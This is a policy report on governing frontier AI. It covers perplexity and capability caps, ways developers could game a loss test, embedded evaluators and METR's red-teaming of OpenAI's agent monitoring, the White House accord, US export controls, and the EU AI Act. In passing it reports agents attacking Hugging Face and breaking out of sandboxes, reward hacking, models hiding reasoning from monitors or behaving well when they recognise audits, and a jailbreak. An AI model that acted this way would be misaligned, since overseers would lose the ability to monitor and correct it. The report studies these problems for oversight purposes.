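To estimate how much a cap could slow progress now, Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models as a group. Capability therefore grew 52% as fast with perplexity held constant (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

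If the same were true of the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move their money and staff to reinforcement learning. But halving the pace would still be a large change, and Ivanov notes that it might be the right amount. The result therefore supports adding a second measure more than it supports dropping the perplexity cap.

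### How a company could cheat

A developer under a cap wants a worse score, and Kaplan argues that it could get one with little sacrifice. It could change how it winds down the last phase of pretraining, add other training goals alongside prediction, or let the test format differ from the format of the training text. All of these can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product. Customers would have no reason to object, because they never see the loss.

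The formula makes this worse, because a few very bad predictions can dominate the average. Suppose a model predicts as well as one with a loss of 0.70, except that it gives a probability of one in a billion to a symbol that makes up 1% of the test. Each appearance of that symbol adds about 20.7 to the total. The overall loss becomes 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 20.7, or 0.90, which is only slightly better than GPT-4's score. The company could then teach the model to use the symbol again during later training.

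Such a trick would be deliberate sabotage, and an inspector who checked the individual predictions would notice it. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate by accident or at the margins than most plausible alternatives. Subtler methods are a bigger problem because a company can have honest reasons for changing how it ends a training run.

Kaplan thinks a capability index is safer in this respect. A company could lower its score only by selling a worse product or lying about the results, and auditors could catch the lie. That argument works well for released models but less well for internal ones, which aren't sold to customers, and the internal ones matter most here. On Anthropic's index, its best unreleased model in November scored 186.3, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released.

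### Whether a cap would make AI more dangerous

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous stage. They could pretrain smaller, cheaper models and train them much harder afterwards. They might also move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where the limit would not apply. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, artificial tasks in which a model earns rewards. A mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score by improper means, and some recently reported alignment failures came from faulty environments.

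Anthropic offered some evidence that better pretraining can make a model behave better. It used automated audits to score misaligned behaviour in four models that had gone through the same later training. The score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

Four models from one company are a small sample, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test. A model that recognises an audit can behave well during it, so the best score may partly reflect better detection of audits.

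OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretrained models will do more of their reasoning where no monitor can read it. Kaplan concedes that this is happening and that Claude Mythos 5.1 had more control than earlier models over what it wrote in its chain of thought. The reply is that AI monitors will improve along with the models they watch. This is only partly convincing, because a better monitor can interpret evidence better but still cannot read reasoning that a model never wrote down. It would have to judge the model by its actions, or by new methods of examining its internal workings. Nobody has yet shown which stage of training becomes dangerous sooner, so limiting only one of them would be risky.

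### What a usable limit would need

A workable version would start with a common test set. An outside body could collect code, ordinary prose and other material written after the models' training data ended, as Ivanov did, and score every model per character. The text would have to stay secret, mainly to stop developers from training a model to predict it badly. The body would also have to replace the text regularly and rerun older models on each new version, so that 0.70 kept the same meaning.

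An independent scorer would then have to run the test, because the developer would not want to give away its model and the scorer could not give away the text. The test could run on secured computers, where the scorer could see the model's probabilities but not copy the model. The scorer would also need records of the training run to confirm that the developer built its finished system from this pretrained model. The rules would have to specify when in training the test took place.

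When METR assessed Anthropic, it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk despite the company's redactions. A scorer could similarly announce only whether a company had crossed the limit.

The agreement would also need a second measure to cover what happens after pretraining. For example, using invented limits, a company might have to stop if its model's loss fell below 0.88 or its capability score rose above 145. GPT-4o and o1 would stay within both limits, but GPT-4.5 would breach the loss limit and o3 would breach the capability limit. Testers would have to give each model the same tools and running time, which Anthropic did not do in its comparison. It tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public versions.

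Kaplan would go further and keep loss as an early warning, alongside a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

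Measuring research matters because a limit on finished models would not stop companies from finding better methods, a problem Zach Stein-Perlman raised in reply to Davidmanheim. Companies could accumulate improvements for a year and use them all when the limit lifted, or a foreign government could steal the improvements and build the stronger model first. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models.

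Even a perfect score would not show when a company could safely continue. To establish that, developers would have to turn Pachocki's milestone into a test that someone could fail. For example, a new monitor might have to catch 99% of planted sabotage attempts by a model that wrote down none of its reasoning. Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers will soon find strong evidence that continuing is safe. If the first company reaches the limit before such a test exists, its rivals and regulators will have to choose between a pause of unknown length and a higher limit.

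## Outside evaluators and the White House accord

A limit on capability or a promised wait between models means little unless outsiders can find out what a company is training. For years AI companies have let outside testers examine their models shortly before release. The testers usually get a nearly finished model for a limited time and report how it behaves. Amodei put embedded evaluators first in his plan for slowing down because he considers their continuing access inside a company the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

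### What a test before release misses

A model can do harm long before it launches as a product. Most of the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI model during a test, so an examination timed for a product launch would have come too late. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and talk to staff.

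Training records can also help outside evaluators interpret test results. Suppose a model scores well on a test of honesty. An evaluator who has only the finished model cannot tell whether training made it honest or merely taught it to pass such tests, but one who can also read the training data can look for material that resembles the test.

Promises about conduct are even harder to check from outside. A finished model would look the same whether or not Anthropic's staff had observed the company's 14-day wait. An evaluator could instead read the usage logs and ask engineers what they had been doing.

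Embedded evaluators are also supposed to report incidents. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after the June alert, an evaluator with no deadline to meet might have asked why. But the evaluator would have needed to notice the alert, know whom to call and have a reason to expect an answer.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September. Six days later the company named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes assessing alignment, testing safeguards and attacking models to find their weaknesses.

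Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and has held early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which was the victim of another company's runaway agents. If those discussions succeed, Hugging Face will help to examine Anthropic, whose own agents have also broken out.

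Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware and a place to work. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). METR will publish its results, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto them. However, it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

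METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows how much that exception can cover. Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence, saying it did so to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. OpenAI had redacted far less of METR's August report.

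Anthropic's reason is respectable, since publishing its methods could speed up the race it wants to slow down. But readers must then trust METR's interpretation of evidence that, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations. One remedy would be to let a government agency or a second evaluator read the full version and say publicly whether it agreed with METR.

Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued for much more disclosure. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was expressing a personal view. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to exchange details in private, so they learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what each publishes. Published evidence also lets scientists who gain little from faster AI join the argument about standards, and helps readers tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts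 that some redactions are necessary, but a report without most of its best evidence can provide few of these benefits.

METR relies mainly on donations, while Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which does not yet exist, and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits these criteria awkwardly at best, because its evaluators will judge the maker of a product that their colleagues use every day.

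Anthropic does not appear to have given any evaluator the power to stop a training run or a release. It says the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. The evaluators can embarrass the company, as METR did when it criticised the February risk report.

### How independent METR is

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that this is nowhere near enough, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

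Other critics suspect METR and similar groups of the opposite bias and fear that they will exaggerate the danger. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about AI.

Both complaints arise because few people know how to examine a frontier model, and many of them trained, worked or socialised together. Applying accountants' rules now would exclude some of the best-qualified examiners. METR has criticised Anthropic, which is some evidence that it will speak out despite friendships, but none of that criticism has yet stopped an Anthropic product launch. A better test will come when an evaluator's finding would delay a model that the company badly wants to release.

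Even a fully independent evaluator would have to use immature methods. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about both the state of the science and the field's independence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### Three weeks at OpenAI

The best evidence that inside access works comes from an exercise that began before Amodei made his proposal. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents for misaligned behaviour. David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research started the test on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and finished on 11 August.

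The evaluators mainly wanted to know what share of the agents' work the system covered, and whether an agent could switch it off or get around it. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents, including the instructions it gives its monitors, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's research and security staff.

METR found several gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI has since said it fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI reports that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

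Two people therefore found in three weeks what nobody could have learned by questioning a finished model, and OpenAI acted on it. But METR has not checked the repairs. The exercise covered the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already making changes. An evaluator who stayed could try the same attacks again in October, which is a practical reason to prefer a permanent post to a visit.

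The exercise also bears on a disagreement about how evaluators should work. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against its developers to pursue aims they did not intend. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims one by one and publish the results. Cotra replies, in effect, that there is not yet much to verify, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague and no company has published a set that covers all the important questions. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate like scientists and produce new evidence.

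The two approaches complement each other more than this suggests, because investigations like Rein and Kaufman's can give companies the numbers they need to make claims worth checking. A claim such as "we monitor our agents" is almost impossible to disprove, while a claim to monitor 99% of their work could turn out to be false. Rein and Kaufman set out to estimate the share of work that is monitored.

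### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement, with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and he signed an executive order the same day directing federal agencies to use it.

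Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish when they train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from getting into other people's systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
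3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies commit to them regardless.

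The accord creates no legal duty. It sets no deadline for companies to appoint an auditor and no penalty for failing to do so, and it gives nobody outside a company the power to halt a release. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

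The third layer is also narrower than it sounds. An auditor can check whether a company's controls are working without asking whether they are strong enough, so a company could pass with a weak safeguard that worked as designed. The auditor then reports to a committee of the board, which may be unable to overrule the chief executive. At Meta, for instance, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

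Still, the accord could make evaluation normal across the industry. Before it, a company that let in outside evaluators had no promise from its rivals to do the same. The regular meetings could also produce common rules on what an evaluator may see. Anthropic says there are no common standards for access or reporting.

It is harder to identify anything the accord has changed so far. Anthropic mentioned it when announcing METR's access in October, but had promised that access before the accord existed. OpenAI has published principles for third-party assessments, and the examination behind its new monitoring had finished in August. Apollo Research writes that frontier companies committed in September to giving evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic appears to have gone furthest in providing it, since METR's known examinations of OpenAI were time-limited visits. Google, Meta and xAI do not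 appear to have announced comparable programmes, and the companies do not appear to have published a standard from their promised meetings.

Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement only two months after the accord, which suggests limited faith in voluntary compliance.

### What bank examiners can do

Amodei cites bank supervision as the precedent for embedded evaluators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has long stationed resident examiners at the largest ones. These examiners read internal reports, question managers and test whether the bank's risk controls work. When they find a problem, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal instruction that the bank's board must answer. If the bank does not fix the problem, the regulator can move on to a written agreement, a public order, fines or restrictions on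 the bank's business.

| | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Auditor under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the appointment | Regulator | Anthropic | The company |
| Basis for access | Law | Anthropic's permission | Voluntary promise |
| Response to a serious problem | Order the bank to fix it | Publish, subject to redactions | Report to the board committee |
| Who normally learns of it | Bank and regulators | The public | The company |
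| Who pays | Banks, through compulsory fees | Mainly METR's donors | Not specified |

Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. The objection is sound, but METR has one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential and may become public only after a bank has failed.

Anthropic's six evaluators are also far fewer than the examiners at a large bank. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 110 federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase. None of them sat in the investment office whose trades lost the bank more than $6 billion that year. With only six people, the evaluators at Anthropic will have to choose very carefully where to look.

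### The warning from Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, examined its own part in the failure in *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (April 2023).

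The supervisors had seen much of the danger. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for that risk, but it failed before they had finished. They also spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its risk management, but never completed it.

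The bank had internal controls and a board, much as the accord recommends for AI companies. In 2022 its models showed that it had exceeded its own limits on interest rate risk, and managers responded by changing the models' assumptions. The review also found that the board did not receive adequate information from management and did not hold managers to account.

The supervisors told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion, which helps explain why they did not insist. An AI evaluator would face the same pressure with poorer evidence. If its estimates were as uncertain as METR's estimates of research acceleration, a company that disliked a finding could always ask for another month of data.

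Delay would also do more harm. Even with Anthropic's 14-day wait, seven months would be long enough for up to 15 generations of models. An evaluator's right to escalate therefore needs deadlines set in advance. For example, a company might have three days to answer a finding that its monitors had missed a class of agents. After that, the evaluator would have to tell the board committee, and a week later a government agency. If each step were automatic, the evaluator wouldn't have to decide alone, while working among friendly colleagues, whether the evidence was strong enough to justify escalating.

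Friendly relations with the people they examine can be enough to compromise evaluators' judgment. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the problems behind the financial crisis. Beim found that the supervisors deferred too much to the banks. Examiners can come to share the views of those they examine, a process called capture, and one person told Beim they had seen it set in within three weeks.

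Bank regulators try to prevent this. The Comptroller's office moves its lead examiners at large banks to other posts after about five years, and senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. AI evaluators would need shorter rotations, because their work changes quickly, and a similar wait before joining a company they evaluated. Rotation has a drawback when there are so few experts, because each move takes an evaluator away from systems they know. A levy on all frontier companies could pay to train more evaluators. If a public body spent the money and assigned the evaluators, no company could choose a lenient one.

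Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors acted too late even though they had a legal right to information and the power to give orders, and METR's team at Anthropic has neither. If Anthropic and its evaluators disagreed about whether a model was safe to release, Anthropic would decide, unless a government had the power to block the release.

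## Government power to hold back a model in the United States and Europe

Evaluators who think a model is unsafe can at most publish their findings, but a government can order the company to withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government did this to Anthropic using export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad. The European Union moved more slowly, writing a law specifically for AI, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has let the European Commission, the EU's executive, restrict frontier models and fine their providers.

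### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at hacking. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text, which gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary arrangement:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
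2. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Developers are free to refuse, and under section 3(c) nothing in the arrangement authorises compulsory licences or government approval for new models. Trump could hardly have gone further on his own. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that courts would quickly have stopped a compulsory scheme unless an existing or new statute authorised it.

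The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, welcomes the order because it standardises early-access schemes that companies already run, such as OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders.

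### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public on 9 June, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Three days later, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

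The letter did not apply to American users. But Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for every customer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign users, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
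| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits its launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 8 July | The government clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic gave a different explanation in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Amazon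 apparently reported the jailbreak, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

Both explanations could be true, since a foreign intelligence service could use a jailbreak. But an American criminal could use it too, and the letter did not bar Americans from using the models. If the jailbreak was the real concern, demanding that Anthropic fix it would have addressed the problem better than a rule about nationality.

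Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the department had made its decision without an interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and cooperate with the government, according to the German broadcaster DW.

### Whether using a model is an export

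Commerce relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce's regulations let it tell a company privately that certain exports need a licence because of the risk that military intelligence services will obtain them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials regularly send such "is informed" letters to chip companies, usually about particular customers in China, but no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

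Export controls are legally difficult to apply to Fable 5 because the model stays on Anthropic's computers and users receive only its answers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the department control remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

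US rules treat some transfers inside the country as exports. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled source code to a foreign colleague there, the law counts this as an export to the colleague's home country. The Commerce Department could argue that access to a model has the same effect, because a rival can question the model millions of times and train its own system on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument a considerable stretch. The same rules exempt compiled software, even though a skilled programmer can, with effort, work out the source code from it.

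Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, has employees in Canada and argues that Commerce exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to decide. Commerce could therefore try the same approach again without knowing whether a court would uphold it.

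### A licence in all but name

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. It told the government in advance and, at the government's request, released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared the models for a broad launch on 8 July.

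Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for Lawfare, and at greater length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounts to a licence, but the steps together let the government decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner sees the June order as an implicit threat to every other company. OpenAI could have refused the government's request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening.

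A White House official disputed this, telling CNBC that the White House does not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Two other people told CNBC that the government had begun to dictate which organisations receive new models early, a choice companies had previously made themselves.

Conner's argument is convincing about June, when one company needed permission to restore its models and another waited for clearance. The evidence comes mostly from a few weeks, so it is harder to show that a permanent system exists. "Licensing" may also be too generous a word. Someone who applies for a driving licence knows what the test covers and can retake it after failing, but Anthropic did not know which standard it had failed. Transformer's article called the arrangement arbitrary and "the worst version" of a licensing regime.

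### What the administration has not disclosed

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline but decided not to publish it. They went through it with selected companies, while companies they had not invited still did not know its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders do not know which models it covers, how the government chooses trusted partners or whether a company may share its model with an allied government before release.

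The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen, 2026). In September it narrowed its request to a few categories, including the framework, the list of trusted partners and the government's legal authority. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found (*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, Bot Mutiny, 2026). The records total 60 pages, and the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

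It makes sense for the government to keep its hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to pass published tests and attackers might learn new methods from them. This reasoning doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing early-access partners, since telling a hospital how to apply would not help anyone break into a network.

Secrecy also makes political misuse difficult to detect. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of Claude, so some observers suspected that the June letter was a punishment. Nobody has shown that it was, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks, but it could have settled the matter by publishing its reasons. Under the present arrangement, the public might never learn of a case like the one Conner imagines, in which a president secretly gives the Republican National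 Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats.

### A task force and several bills

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. A president can set up such a body without Congress, and it could give companies a single point of contact in an emergency. But a president cannot grant it powers that no agency already has. An agency with statutory authority would still have to issue any order to stop a model, as Commerce did in June.

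Congress could provide clearer authority, but as of early December it does not appear to have passed a law on the release of frontier models. Several proposals exist:

- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require developers to evaluate certain models before deploying them.
- A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set rules for transparency, risk assessment and security testing of frontier models.
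- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced with others, would require companies to build in a way to shut their systems down.
- The Frontier Act is another early attempt to govern these models, which Conner mentions alongside the kill switch bill.

State laws complicate the negotiations. A bipartisan draft from June would create a national framework and temporarily override some of those laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Companies would then follow one set of rules, but states that already regulate frontier models would have to trust Congress to regulate them equally well.

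Some people oppose the kill switch because they think it would be dangerous in itself. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* makes this argument. One security risk is that an attacker who gained control of the switch could shut down every hospital and bank that depended on the model. A legal power to order a company to stop carries less of this risk, but it works only if the company still controls the model.

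Anthropic and Conner both want Congress to create such a power, although both object to what the administration did in June. Anthropic asks for a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Conner wants restrictions to be temporary, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the restrictions.

### What the AI Act allows

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the legal category that includes Claude and GPT. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations. The rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

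The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can now demand documents from the company that provides a model. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

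Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the code applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's report would have been due on 25 July. California's law would have allowed ten more days if it had applied.

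The Commission has not yet used its strongest powers on OpenAI or Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the AI Office was already looking into attacks by the companies' agents on other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers on 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month.

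### Whether the research exemption applies

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during tests inside the companies. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company puts it on the market. Legislators wanted to avoid burdening scientists with rules for products that might never exist.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached the internet and broke into another company. OpenAI could reply that it never intended to test anything outside its sandbox. The Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which favours OpenAI's reading.

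The answer may also differ by model. The exemption is strongest for the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. It is weaker for GPT-5.6, which also took part, because the US government had cleared that model for a broad launch three days before the break-in began. It is weakest for a model such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

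The outcome of this argument will determine whether the Commission can act on an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory, or only on one that misbehaves for a customer. If the Commission wins, companies will have to prepare for European scrutiny of experiments they run in California.

### Fast orders and slow laws

| | US export controls, June 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 3 days from Fable 5's release to the order | More than 5 years from the proposal to enforcement powers |
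| Legal basis | General export law, in a new interpretation | A law written for AI |
| Published rules | None on which models to restrict | The Act and a code of practice |
| Where the model disappears | Worldwide, in practice | The EU |
| Company's chance to respond | After the order, by negotiating or suing | Before a fine, with an appeal to the EU's courts |

The first row exaggerates the difference, because the American law dated from 2018 and Congress had also taken time to write it. A fairer comparison starts when each government had its powers, but the Commission is slow by that measure too. It could enforce the Act from 2 August, when it already knew about the attack on Hugging Face, but four months later it had not opened a formal investigation.

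Governments most need to act quickly when a model is already causing harm. If the Fable 5 jailbreak had let anyone attack a power grid, four months of correspondence would have been too slow. But if Anthropic's account is correct, the June order removed a product used by hundreds of millions of people over flaws that other models could also find. A hearing might have revealed this in a day or two.

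A law could combine the two approaches by making emergency orders expire. For example, an agency might be able to withdraw a model immediately, but only for 14 days unless it published its reasons and persuaded a judge, who could read classified evidence in private. The order of 12 June would then have lapsed on 26 June, the day Commerce began to relax it. A president could still target a disliked company, but the rule would limit the damage to two weeks and force the government to explain itself.

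The European procedure offers more, though not complete, protection against a sudden political decision. Both companies are American, and governments in a trade dispute could bargain over whether to open or drop a case. Slow proceedings give them more time to do so.

### Models used only inside the company

Both systems mainly concern what a company offers to others. But during a fast transition, a model may have its greatest effect by helping to build its successor, before anyone outside the company can use it.

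Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January and plans to give it to its first outside partners on 1 June. Under the American framework, the government might first see it on 2 May. By then the company could have used the model for four months to speed up its research, and the next model might be almost ready. Even a perfect review would come after the model's most important work was done.

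The review might also miss a model's ability to do AI research. The June order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities, so it could exclude a model that is excellent at AI research but only average at hacking. Companies may also weaken the version they sell. The America First Policy Institute notes that Fable 5 has reduced abilities in AI research, cyber and biology. Testing the public version would therefore underestimate what Anthropic's own researchers can do with the full version.

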